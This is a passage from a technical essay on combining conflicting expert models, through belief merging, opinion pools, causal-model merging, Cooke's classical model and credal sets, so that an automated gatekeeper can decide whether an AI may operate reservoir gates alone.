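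A small difference in weights breaks the reservoir experts' three-way tie. If A's weight is 1.01 and the others' weights are 1, the sum selects A's world and the AI gets permission. If B or C has the slightly higher weight instead, the AI doesn't get permission. Nobody can measure an engineer's reliability that accurately, so a permission should not depend on so small a difference.

Liberatore (2022) argues in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information* that equal weights are not neutral either. Two identical thermometers side by side may be equally reliable, but two experts rarely are, and not knowing which expert is more reliable is different from knowing that they are equally reliable. With the fourth expert, for example, equal weights select S. If people then learn that B is twice as reliable as each of the others, A's and B's worlds tie at 6, and S becomes an open question.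 The new information weakens the conclusion, which suggests that the first conclusion was too strong.

Liberatore tries every combination of positive weights and accepts only what holds under all of them. At the reservoir, some weights select A's world, others B's or C's, but none selects the world in which both devices are inadequate. In the merged model, therefore, at least one device is adequate and S is left open, even with the fourth expert. This seems the right default for a permission when nobody has measured how reliable the experts are. If their records later justify narrower ranges of weights, the same method will give stronger conclusions.

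### Cost and software

Like checking consistency, merging by distance is hard because the number of worlds grows quickly and no known method is fast in every case. Almeida and Casals report the same difficulty for AGM revision and add that approximations may lose the theory's guarantees. A world model would probably have to separately merge small groups of connected statements, such as those about one gate and its sensors.

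In 2011, Konieczny and Pino Pérez named only five implementations of merging and found no comparison of their speed. In August 2026, Almeida and Casals still described a gap between theory and practice. They argue the theory is now mature enough to build into working systems, and that designers should look again at programs from the 1970s and 1980s. These programs included *truth maintenance systems*, which record the reasons for each belief so that software can withdraw it when a reason fails. A world model with good provenance would already contain much of that information.

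*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tests a combination of belief merging and language models on film reviews. A language model extracted critics' opinions on seven aspects of a film, such as plot and pacing. A distance-based rule merged these opinions, and another language model wrote a summary from the result. The paper compares this method with having a language model combine the reviews as it writes the summary.

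A third model, GPT-4.1, scored how clearly the summaries conveyed disagreement, on a scale from 1 to 10. Merging before summarizing raised a small Llama model's score from 1.18 to 6.42 but lowered GPT-5's from 6.66 to 5.13, so stronger models may not need a separate merging step and may even lose detail because of it. The step might still be worth including in an oversight system because people can inspect it, and because a fixed formula always gives the same result for the same inputs.

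The experiment measured how faithfully summaries represented the critics' views. It could not test whether those views were correct, because there is no correct answer to whether a film's pacing is good. A test for oversight would need old disputes about valves, sensors or similar devices whose true condition engineers later established. Researchers could then count how often each merging rule would have resulted in a permission that should have been refused.

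## Combining experts' probabilities and causal models

Belief merging works with statements that are true or false, but a verifier usually needs a probability. The three reservoir experts put the probability that a storm causes an overflow at 0.0005, 0.02 and 0.05, and the agreed limit is 0.01. An *opinion pool* is a formula that combines several probabilities into one. In this case, the choice of formula determines whether the AI may operate the gates alone.

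### The linear and logarithmic pools

The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If expert *i* gives an event probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The *logarithmic pool* raises each expert's probability for an outcome to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results together, and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1 across all possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as taking the weighted geometric mean of the experts' odds, p/(1 − p). The reservoir experts' odds are 0.00050, 0.0204 and 0.0526. With equal weights, their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, which gives a probability of about 0.0081.

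| Pool, with equal weights | Overflow risk | May the AI operate alone? | Overflow risk if A had said 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0235 | no | 0.0250 |
| Median | 0.02 | no | 0.02 |
| Logarithmic | 0.0081 | yes | 0.0172 |

The last column shows that permission under the logarithmic pool depends on A's estimate of one overflow in 2,000 storms. An estimate of one in 200 would have led to refusal under the logarithmic pool too, yet nobody has seen enough storms at one dam to tell these two figures apart. If A had entered zero, the logarithmic pool's probability would have been zero whatever B and C believed. With B and C weighted equally, A needs more than 72% of the total weight to get permission under the linear pool, but only 28% under the logarithmic one.

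Weighting experts equally is itself an assumption about their evidence. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, look for the single probability closest to several conflicting estimates. One measure of closeness leads to the geometric mean of odds, and the same measure with its two arguments swapped leads to the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean has a natural justification if each expert's estimate is a frequency from separate observations and is weighted by the number of those observations. Suppose A had seen one overflow in 2,000 storms at similar dams, B one in 50 and C one in 20. The linear pool would then give a risk of three in 2,070, or 0.0014, which is low enough for permission. If all three were guessing, this argument would give no reason to weight A's estimate more heavily.

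*An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* (Romeijn, 2020) offers another way to choose a weight. Under certain assumptions, the weight one person should give a peer is the probability that the peer would endorse a statement if it were true, minus the probability that they would endorse it if it were false. An engineer who approves 90% of good valves and 30% of bad ones would get a weight of 0.6. People can at least measure this, but Romeijn's result covers only two people and one statement.

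### What each pool preserves

A pool has the *marginalisation property* if adding up the probabilities of several outcomes before pooling gives the same result as adding them up afterwards. The linear pool has this property but the logarithmic pool doesn't, which can have serious consequences for a gatekeeper.

Suppose two experts both put the total risk of overflow at 0.02 but disagree about the cause. One attributes 0.019 to the valve and 0.001 to the sensor, and the other does the reverse. The logarithmic pool gives each cause √(0.019 × 0.001), or 0.0044, and gives "no overflow" 0.98. After rescaling, the total risk is 0.0088. This is below the limit of 0.01, so the AI may operate alone, although both experts think the risk is twice the limit. Pooling only the totals would have given 0.02. Under the logarithmic pool, splitting an outcome into finer categories can therefore lower its total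 risk enough to let the AI operate alone.

A pool is *externally Bayesian* if it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling. The logarithmic pool can have this property, but the linear pool generally does not. Suppose a river gauge shows a rise that all three reservoir experts consider ten times as likely before an overflow as otherwise. The linear pool gives a risk of 0.173 if the experts update before pooling and 0.194 if the update comes after. The logarithmic pool gives 0.075 in either order. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) shows that the logarithmic pool's weights must add up to 1 for the order not to matter. If each of the three experts had a weight of 1, the pool would count the gauge reading three times.

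Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, summarise why no method of pooling experts' probabilities has every desirable property. A pool that adopts any distribution all the experts share must be linear to satisfy the marginalisation property and logarithmic to satisfy external Bayesianity. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that such a pool can satisfy both only by copying one expert's distribution.

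Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Dennis Lindley objected that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and needn't behave like one person's. That objection is weak for oversight, because the verifier will use the pooled distribution as if it were one person's belief. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that external Bayesianity is unappealing when experts start from different prior beliefs. In the gauge example, pooling first effectively gives more weight to B and C, who considered a rise more likely than A did. That seems right, so an oversight system with a linear pool should pool before updating.

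Marginalisation has also drawn criticism. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two professors where Richard Nixon lives and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers to the second question show which professor to trust on the first, but a linear pool with fixed weights does not use that information. Reviewers of a world model should therefore read an expert's whole submission before they set that expert's weight.

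The linear pool still seems the better default for permissions. If every expert considers a risk too high, the pooled estimate will be too high as well, and no single expert can make it zero. But a single pooled number doesn't show that the experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, whereas a set of probabilities would.

### Why a model must not be merged part by part

The linear pool can give wrong results if people apply it to the wrong quantities. Suppose two experts agree that sensor failures and valve failures are independent. An optimist puts the probability of each at 0.01, and a pessimist puts it at 0.2. The table compares pooling their complete distributions with pooling each device's failure probability and then multiplying the two pooled probabilities.

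| Event | Optimist | Pessimist | Complete distributions pooled | Merged part by part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor fails | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Both devices fail | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| At least one fails | 0.0199 | 0.36 | 0.190 | 0.199 |

Merging part by part almost halves the estimated probability that both devices fail. If the limit for that probability were 0.015, the AI would get a permission that the experts' pooled beliefs don't support. Every entry in the merged model would still look reasonable, because 0.105 is the correct pooled probability of failure for each device.

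Multiplying 0.105 by 0.105 is an error because the two failures are no longer independent after pooling. If the sensor fails, the pessimist is probably right, so the valve is more likely to fail too. Its probability of failure in the pooled distribution rises from 0.105 to 0.191.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists the loss of independence among the standard objections to linear pooling. For a gatekeeper, this loss seems more like an advantage, because the dependence represents real uncertainty about which expert to believe. The logarithmic pool keeps the two failures independent in this example, but it gives a probability of only 0.0023 that both occur.

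### Combining Bayesian networks

Experts often write probabilities into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows lead into each variable from its *parents*, the variables it directly depends on. Each variable has a table with its probability for every combination of its parents' values. Pennock and Wellman show that if merge software averages these tables one by one, the result depends on which way the arrows point.

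Suppose two experts estimate the probabilities of a strong west wind and high water at the dam. The first puts the probability of the wind at 0.2, and the probability of high water at 0.4 with the wind and 0.6 without it. The second's estimates, in the same order, are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. If the model's arrow runs from wind to water, averaging the experts' probability tables gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for wind and high water together. If both experts reverse the arrow and recalculate their tables without changing their beliefs, averaging gives 0.33. Pooling their full joint distributions linearly with equal weights gives 0.36.

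Pennock and Wellman prove that this also happens with pools other than averages. No pool that depends only on the experts' beliefs can at once work table by table, adopt unanimous beliefs and avoid copying one expert. They also prove that no reasonable pool can preserve every independence between two events that the experts agree on. The logarithmic pool usually loses the independence of two causes that share an effect. In the reservoir, sensor failures and valve failures can both lead to an overflow. Pooling the experts' distributions over all three events logarithmically generally makes the failures dependent, even though every expert considers them independent.

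The logarithmic pool preserves the structure of *Markov networks*, which connect variables with lines instead of arrows. The merged network has a line wherever at least one expert drew one. Modellers can convert Bayesian networks into Markov networks, merge them and convert the result back, but the conversion adds connections, and the probability tables can grow exponentially.

The linear pool is simpler to apply if the experts' networks are left separate. Software computes the probability of an overflow from each network and averages the results, which gives the same result as pooling the complete distributions. Pennock and Wellman describe a prototype by Ng and Abramson that diagnosed diseases of the lymph system by combining experts' networks at the time of each query. This method only works if the probability can be computed from every expert's model. A hydrologist who has modelled the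 river but not the dam can't supply a probability of overflow.

### When causal models are compatible

A gatekeeper also has to predict what will happen if the AI acts, which probabilities alone don't determine. Open gates may often coincide with high water because operators open them when the water is high, but opening a gate still lowers the water. A *causal model* has an equation for each variable that shows how its value depends on others. To predict the effect of an action, the modeller replaces one equation with a fixed value, such as "gate 1 is open".

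Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, define when two such models can be merged. For each variable that both models explain, one model must contain at least as much information as the other. In the earlier example of a hydrologist's arrow straight from rain to water level and an engineer's chain through debris and a blocked gate, the engineer's model contains at least as much information about the water level if three conditions hold:

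- The hydrologist's direct causes of the water level are the nearest causes in the engineer's model that both models share. Here, that is rain.
- In the engineer's model, outside influences reach the water level only through those shared causes.
- Whenever the shared variables other than the water level have the same values in both models, both models predict the same water level.

The merged model then takes its equation for the water level from the engineer's model. For other variables, it may use the hydrologist's equation because the hydrologist's model is more informative.

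The second condition fails if the engineer adds that a worn hinge can also block the gate, because wear doesn't depend on rain. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore also allow models to be compatible relative to *default values*, such as a hinge in good order. They prove that, under full compatibility, every conclusion from either model still holds in the merged model as long as the outside factors that only one expert considered keep their default values. The order of merging compatible models doesn't affect the result. A world model would have to record and check these defaults, since the hydrologist's conclusions might not hold once the hinge wears out.

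Some models remain incompatible. In one example, two experts advise an aid agency on famine. One believes that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, and the other believes that it causes famine directly and has no effect on yields. Neither model is a more detailed version of the other, so the definition doesn't allow a merge. Bradley, Dietrich and List had earlier proved that no rule for merging arbitrary causal diagrams satisfies a set of apparently reasonable conditions. Alrajeh and colleagues avoid this result mainly by refusing to merge incompatible models. They also drop a requirement of neutrality, which they consider unreasonable.

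Dividing models into submodels lets people merge the parts on which experts agree, even when the whole models can't be merged. Two experts on radicalisation in prisons gave different causes for disorder among inmates, but their submodels of how prisons keep out radical groups were compatible. In a British inquiry into a child's death, each expert knew one part of the case, such as the police, the courts or social services. A reservoir model could be divided in the same way, so that people could merge the river submodels despite a dispute about the valve.

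### Weighting rival causal models

For incompatible models, Alrajeh and colleagues calculate a probability for each possible merged model:

1. Give each expert a probability of being right, and treat these probabilities as independent.
2. List every group of experts whose models are compatible. Each group has one merged model.
3. For each group, calculate the probability that exactly its members are right and everyone else is wrong.
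4. Rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In the famine example, a third expert adds that corruption causes political conflict. The three experts are right with probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The first is incompatible with the other two, who are compatible with each other.

| Who is right | Calculation | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
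| Only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

The agency can then add up the probabilities of all the models in which a proposed measure would work. At the reservoir, a gatekeeper could do the same for the models in which a plan avoids an overflow.

The calculation assumes that at least one expert is right. If the agency allowed for all three being wrong, that possibility would get a probability of about 18%, more than the first expert's model gets. A safety case should include this possibility, since treating it as zero makes the result look more certain than it is. The number of groups can also double with each additional expert. Alrajeh and colleagues expect only a few experts, so a model with thousands of contributors would have to use the method separately for each local dispute.

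### Delphi and Cooke's classical model

*Structured elicitation* tries to improve experts' estimates before a formula pools them. Formal expert judgement entered science with the Delphi studies of the 1960s, according to Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment*. In a Delphi study, experts give their estimates anonymously, a facilitator sends everyone a summary with the reasons, and the experts revise over several rounds. This can expose misunderstandings, such as experts using "closed" in two senses, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But experts may move towards the group's median without having learned anything, so agreement after three rounds is not evidence that the estimate is accurate.

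Roger Cooke's *classical model*, which he developed in the late 1980s, tests the experts instead. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the procedure:

1. Analysts write calibration questions from the experts' own field. The analysts know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.
2. For each quantity, an expert usually states three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
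3. The *calibration score* compares how often the true answers fell into each range with those probabilities. It is the p-value of a statistical test, so it is close to zero if a well-calibrated expert would be very unlikely to do so badly.
4. The *information score* is higher if the expert's ranges are narrower.
5. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Analysts choose the cut-off that gives the pooled distribution itself the best score.
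6. The linear pool combines the experts' distributions for the questions that matter.

Small differences in the answers can have a large effect on the weights. Suppose two engineers answer ten questions. All ten true values fall inside the first engineer's 90% ranges, five on each side of the median, which gives a calibration score of 0.55. For the second engineer, three values fall below the ranges, three fall above and four fall inside, which gives a score of 0.0018. If their information scores are equal, the first engineer gets about 300 times as much weight. Narrower ranges would raise the second engineer's information score, but hardly enough to make up for the difference in calibration.

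### How much performance weights help

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the questions in each study, scored the pool on the other 20%, and averaged the results over all possible splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The combined score, which multiplies calibration by information, was typically 1.63 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights. In an earlier test on 33 of these studies, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weights did better in 26.

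The whole gain came from narrower ranges. Equal weights were better calibrated, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss, worth accepting for more informative answers. That is reasonable if a decision-maker has to choose between two projects, but a gatekeeper that must not underestimate a risk might prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce.

Pooling experts' whole distributions gave better estimates than averaging their medians, even without performance weights. In one study, experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, the average of the medians had a typical error 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times that of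 the performance-weighted pool. The equally weighted pool's typical error was therefore only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's.

Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges is worse. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6, where neither expert thinks the value is likely to be.

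Equal weights would make sense if differences between experts were mostly luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each of 49 panels 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mixture of real answers. If only luck separated the real experts, about two or three panels should have had an average calibration above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Some experts are therefore better than others at judging their own uncertainty. About three quarters of the 530 experts would have failed a calibration test at the usual 5% level.

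Critics have asked whether the method keeps its advantage on new questions. Robert Clemen, the first to ask, found an advantage in nine of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage when they extended the set to 40. Cooke replies that their approach, which removes one question at a time, is biased against performance weights, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly. Cooke's own tests avoid this bias by removing more questions, but he has an interest in the outcome. The data are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

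The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, analysts calculated weights from different subsets of 16 calibration questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one subset, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the subset. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a similar objection by Bolger and Rowe, that performance weights are uncertain, a problem equal weights avoid.

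The newest criticism, from Calleo, concerns calibration questions whose answers share a cause. One unusually wet year, for example, can make an expert miss ten questions about rivers. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in Calleo's model, no number of questions provides more information than about 15 independent ones. Calleo offers corrected scores, but they depend on how the analyst models the correlations.

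A world model with thousands of edits can't have a classical-model study for each number. Cooke and colleagues say that good calibration questions take time to find and that qualified analysts are even harder to find. A realistic approach would be to use the method only for the few probabilities that determine permissions, such as the chance that the backup valve fails.

### Pooling human and AI forecasts

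AI assistants will also contribute probabilities, and researchers have begun to test how well these combine with human ones. They usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

*ForecastGym* (2026) compared forecasts from four language models with prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events. The table gives scores for the last forecasts before each question closed.

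| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.217 |
| Mean of four models | 0.219 |
| Median of four models | 0.215 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 |
| One fifth models, four fifths market | 0.179 |
| Market alone | 0.176 |

Averaging the models gave almost no improvement over the best one, and combining them with the market gave slightly worse forecasts than the market alone. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found a larger gap, with the average of several models scoring about twice as badly as a market. In an earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, however, a crowd of 12 models matched about 900 human forecasters. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* attributes the difference to the human forecasters, who were volunteers making predictions at one point in time, while traders in a market keep reacting to news and to each other.

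No prediction market covers the valves of a single reservoir. Experts who each enter a number and don't revisit it are more like the volunteers than the traders, so AI forecasts may be more useful in a world model than the comparisons with markets suggest.

Pooling forecasts helps more when the forecasters make different errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses the standard result that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus a measure of how much they differ. Suppose two models forecast 0.1 and 0.3 for an event that doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The pooled forecast, 0.2, has a squared error of 0.04, which is 0.01 lower because the forecasts differ. Averaging two identical forecasts would not reduce the error. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports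 that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a weaker forecaster with independent errors can therefore add more than a stronger one that duplicates the others' forecasts.

Pooling can also make a good forecast worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best forecaster. Combining its forecasts with those of the best human gave a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than the model's own, and every larger group also did worse than the model alone. But nobody knew beforehand which forecaster would be best, so simply using that one was not an option.

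Calibration questions might identify reliable forecasters in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models. Equal weights were competitive when all the models were good. Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable models, because the calibration questions identified them. An open world model would probably have unreliable contributors too, which is a reason to test AI assistants before their numbers affect a permission.

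People can also work with AI on their forecasts before the forecasts are pooled. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made human forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident, though the study didn't establish why.

### Calibration for rare catastrophes

All these methods learn from outcomes, and rare catastrophes provide few of them. To show with 95% confidence that the risk of overflow is below 0.01 per storm, people would have to observe 299 storms in a row without an overflow. At ten heavy storms a year, that would take about thirty years.

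The choice of score matters more for rare events. If the true risk is B's figure, 0.02, A's Brier score will be only 2% worse than B's in the long run, although A underestimates the risk by a factor of forty. A's *logarithmic score*, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, will be 56% worse. The logarithmic score is the better choice for a gatekeeper, but almost all of the difference comes from the rare storms in which the reservoir overflows. Until one of those storms happens, A will score slightly better than B on both measures.

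Cooke's method avoids waiting because it scores experts on other questions. Colson and Cooke point out that people ask for expert judgement because they can rarely observe the quantity that interests them. For the reservoir, analysts could ask about peak inflows in past storms, or about closing times in tests the experts haven't seen. But 5% and 95% values test an expert's judgement of events that happen about one time in twenty, so doing well on them doesn't show that the expert can distinguish one in 200 from one in 2,000.

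Near misses are a more direct substitute. Storms that bring the water within half a metre of the top of the dam are more common than overflows, and an expert whose model predicts too few of them probably underestimates overflows as well. Records from other dams also add more storms to the data, provided those dams really are similar.

Engineers can also test components. Suppose an overflow requires both the sensor and the valve to fail. If each device passes 59 tests in a row, its failure probability is below 1 in 20 with 95% confidence, which suggests a risk of double failure below 1 in 400. Checking that figure directly would take about 1,200 storms. The estimate assumes that the two devices fail independently, but a storm that cuts the power could disable both at once. Tests on separate days in dry weather would not reveal this, so the experts would still have to estimate the probability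 of a common failure.

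## Keeping rival models and checking plans against all of them

If modellers don't know whether one cause could disable both the sensor and the valve, they can keep a model for each possibility and check the AI's plan against all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives such unknown connections as one reason to work with several probabilities at once.

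The retained models form a credal set, and the highest probability that any of them gives an event is the event's *upper probability*. A gatekeeper can use the set by passing a plan only if its risk is at or below the limit under every retained model. In symbols, if M is the set of models and r(m, plan) is the plan's risk under model m, the largest r(m, plan) for any m in M must not exceed 0.01. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* describes taking the least favourable of the experts' evaluations as a prudent way of pooling them.

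The table applies the rule to the three reservoir experts' models. It adds two invented plans in which operators lower the water before the storm.

| Plan | A | B | C | Worst case | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI operates alone | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no |
| AI operates alone, water half a metre lower | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.015 | no |
| AI operates alone, water one metre lower | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.008 | yes |

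The AI is not allowed to operate alone at the normal water level. It is allowed to when the water is a metre lower, even though the experts still disagree about the sensor and the valve. Looking for a plan that passes in every model can be quicker than settling the dispute.

### Why software can merge additions but not deletions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the rule with a committee whose members have different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. The others could outvote that member. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, its estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

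Combined with the properties of sets, this leads to an argument about merging. The argument is a derivation from the definitions above, not a published theorem:

1. If at least one retained model does not understate a plan's risk, the worst case in the set is at least as high as the true risk. Any plan that passes is then within the limit in reality.
2. Adding a model can raise the worst case but never lower it, so it can only shrink the set of plans that pass.
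3. Set union is commutative, associative and idempotent, so copies that merge by union converge, as grow-only sets do.
4. Software can therefore merge additions automatically. The merged set never permits a plan that one of the copies would have refused.
5. Deleting a model, or narrowing the range of probabilities it allows, can lower the worst case and let the AI do more. Somebody has to decide whether that is justified.

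Under this arrangement, A, B and C can all enter their models without anyone choosing between them. Duplicates also do no harm, because a hundred copies of A's model don't change the worst case, though they would dominate a vote or an average.

The guarantee fails if the truth lies outside every retained model. B doubts only the valve and C doubts only the sensor, but both could be right, and no expert has modelled a reservoir where both devices are inadequate. With the water a metre lower, the true risk might then be 0.03 while the highest estimate from any retained model is still 0.008. More models from people who overlook the same possibility wouldn't help. Bengio and colleagues' bounds likewise require the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero. They note that if the true theory is missing, a large amount of independent data will favour the candidates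 closest to it. But closeness means overall fit to the data, and a model can predict ordinary river levels well and still understate rare floods.

A model can be wrong about some things as long as it doesn't understate the risk of the plan in question. Engineers can therefore add deliberately crude models, such as one in which every power cut disables both devices.

Adding a complete rival model can only tighten permissions, but other kinds of contribution can loosen them. If the valve passes a series of tests, the results will lower B's estimate and may allow a plan that was previously blocked, so someone should check them before they take effect. When an expert corrects an existing model, software can add the corrected version immediately and keep the old one until somebody approves its removal. A report that the valve has become slower would then take effect at once, while a report that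 it has become faster would have to wait for that approval.

Additions also take time to reach every copy, even with automatic merging. If C's model hasn't reached the gatekeeper's copy, the gatekeeper may approve a plan that it would reject if it had the full set. The gatekeeper could fetch any missing models from the other copies before each important decision, or grant permissions that expire after a few hours.

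Even deletions that look harmless need coordination. Removing A's model would change none of the three results in the table, because that model never determines the worst case. But if the set contains two identical models, two contributors might each delete a different one as redundant, and merging both deletions would leave neither. If deletions empty the set, every plan passes, because there is no model under which it could fail. A gatekeeper should therefore refuse all plans when it has no models.

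### Union, intersection and mixtures

Experts may also contribute ranges instead of single figures. In an example from *Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities* (Cano, Moral and Verdegay-López, 2013), one source puts the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn between 0.75 and 0.85, and another puts it between 0.8 and 0.9. The intersection is 0.8 to 0.85, and the union is 0.75 to 0.9. The intersection is appropriate if both sources are right, and the union if at least one is.

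A merge rule can make copies converge and still be unsafe. Intersection is also commutative, associative and idempotent, so copies merged by intersection would converge. But each new contribution could then only shrink the set of models and let the AI do more. If B put the risk between 0.015 and 0.025 and C put it between 0.04 and 0.06, the intersection would be empty, and every plan would pass because there would be no models left to check it against.

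In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana discuss Robert Nau's objection to both the union and the intersection. The union only grows as more people contribute, and it reflects the least informative opinions, although a larger group ought to be able to reach a more precise view. The intersection may be empty, and otherwise it tends to be too narrow. Neither gives better-informed experts more weight. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that the union is meant to find common ground, which shrinks as more people join, and that a group should reduce its uncertainty by gathering evidence. That reply suits a gatekeeper, because the speed at which a valve closes doesn't depend on how many experts hold each opinion about it.

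Keeping a set of models also avoids Genest's impossibility result, which applies to pools that produce a single number. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that a set of the experts' distributions satisfies unanimity, the marginalisation property and external Bayesianity together. External Bayesianity means that updating on new evidence, such as a rise in a river gauge, gives the same set whether the update comes before or after the merge.

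Many theorists also include every weighted average of the retained distributions, which expands the set to its *convex hull*. This does not change the worst case for a fixed event, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged. For example, a mixture with 30% of B's model and 70% of C's gives a risk of 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.041, which is below C's 0.05. So a gatekeeper that checks only the three original models makes the same decision as one that checks all their mixtures.

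The hull can break independence assumptions, though, as linear pooling does. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* gives the example of someone who knows that a coin's tosses are independent and that the probability of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. An equal mixture of the two extremes gives heads a probability of 0.3 on each toss but gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.13, while independence would require 0.09. Anyone who bets at the mixture's odds can lose money on average. An opponent who sells them a ticket that pays $100 on two heads, and buys from them a ticket that pays $150 on heads followed by tails, makes an expected profit whenever the true probability of heads is strictly between 0.1 and 0.5. The expected profit is $10 if that probability is 0.3.

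At the reservoir, mixtures could violate a constraint that the sensor and the valve fail independently, and a consistency check would then report a contradiction that no expert had asserted. Mixtures could also affect the AI's choice between plans that pass, because a plan can be best under a mixture without being best under any contributed model. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show that the plain set preserves independence. The hull preserves only a weaker property. If all the experts consider two failures independent, learning that one has occurred doesn't change the range of probabilities for the other.

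Cano and colleagues accept the loss because convex sets are easier to compute with. They also have in mind experiments that begin with a random choice, such as picking one of two urns before drawing a ball, which a mixture describes correctly. But the same backup valve is in place for every storm, and it is either sound or defective. For a world model, it seems better to store only the models people have contributed.

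### When new evidence widens the range

New evidence can make a credal set less precise, which is called *dilation*. Suppose there will be an overflow tonight if and only if the backup valve is faulty, and everyone puts the probability of a fault at 0.008, which is low enough that the AI may operate alone. A lamp in the control room reliably distinguishes a faulty valve from a sound one, but the wiring diagram is lost. One engineer is 90% sure that the lamp lights up when the valve is faulty, and another is 90% sure that it lights up when the valve is sound.

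| | Probability of a fault, first engineer | Probability of a fault, second engineer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone looks | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| The lamp is on | 0.068 | 0.0009 | 0.068 |
| The lamp is off | 0.0009 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

Whatever the lamp shows, the worst case rises above the limit and the gatekeeper withdraws the permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more extreme case. Someone starts with a probability of exactly one half that a fair coin has landed heads, and either of two possible observations widens that probability to the whole range from 0 to 1.

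Neither engineer has reasoned badly. Each one's estimate, averaged over the two possible readings, is still 0.008. But operators who want to keep the permission have a reason not to look at the lamp. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore whether a different updating rule, or a limit on which credal sets count as reasonable, could avoid dilation. The wider range seems acceptable for a gatekeeper because it exposes a real disagreement about the wiring, which an electrician can settle.

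The range of probabilities is the same whether the lamp is on or off, but the engineers' estimates swap when it changes. Once the electrician has traced the wiring, the lamp shows whether the valve is faulty. A world model should therefore store the full models and the observations, not only the highest and lowest probabilities.

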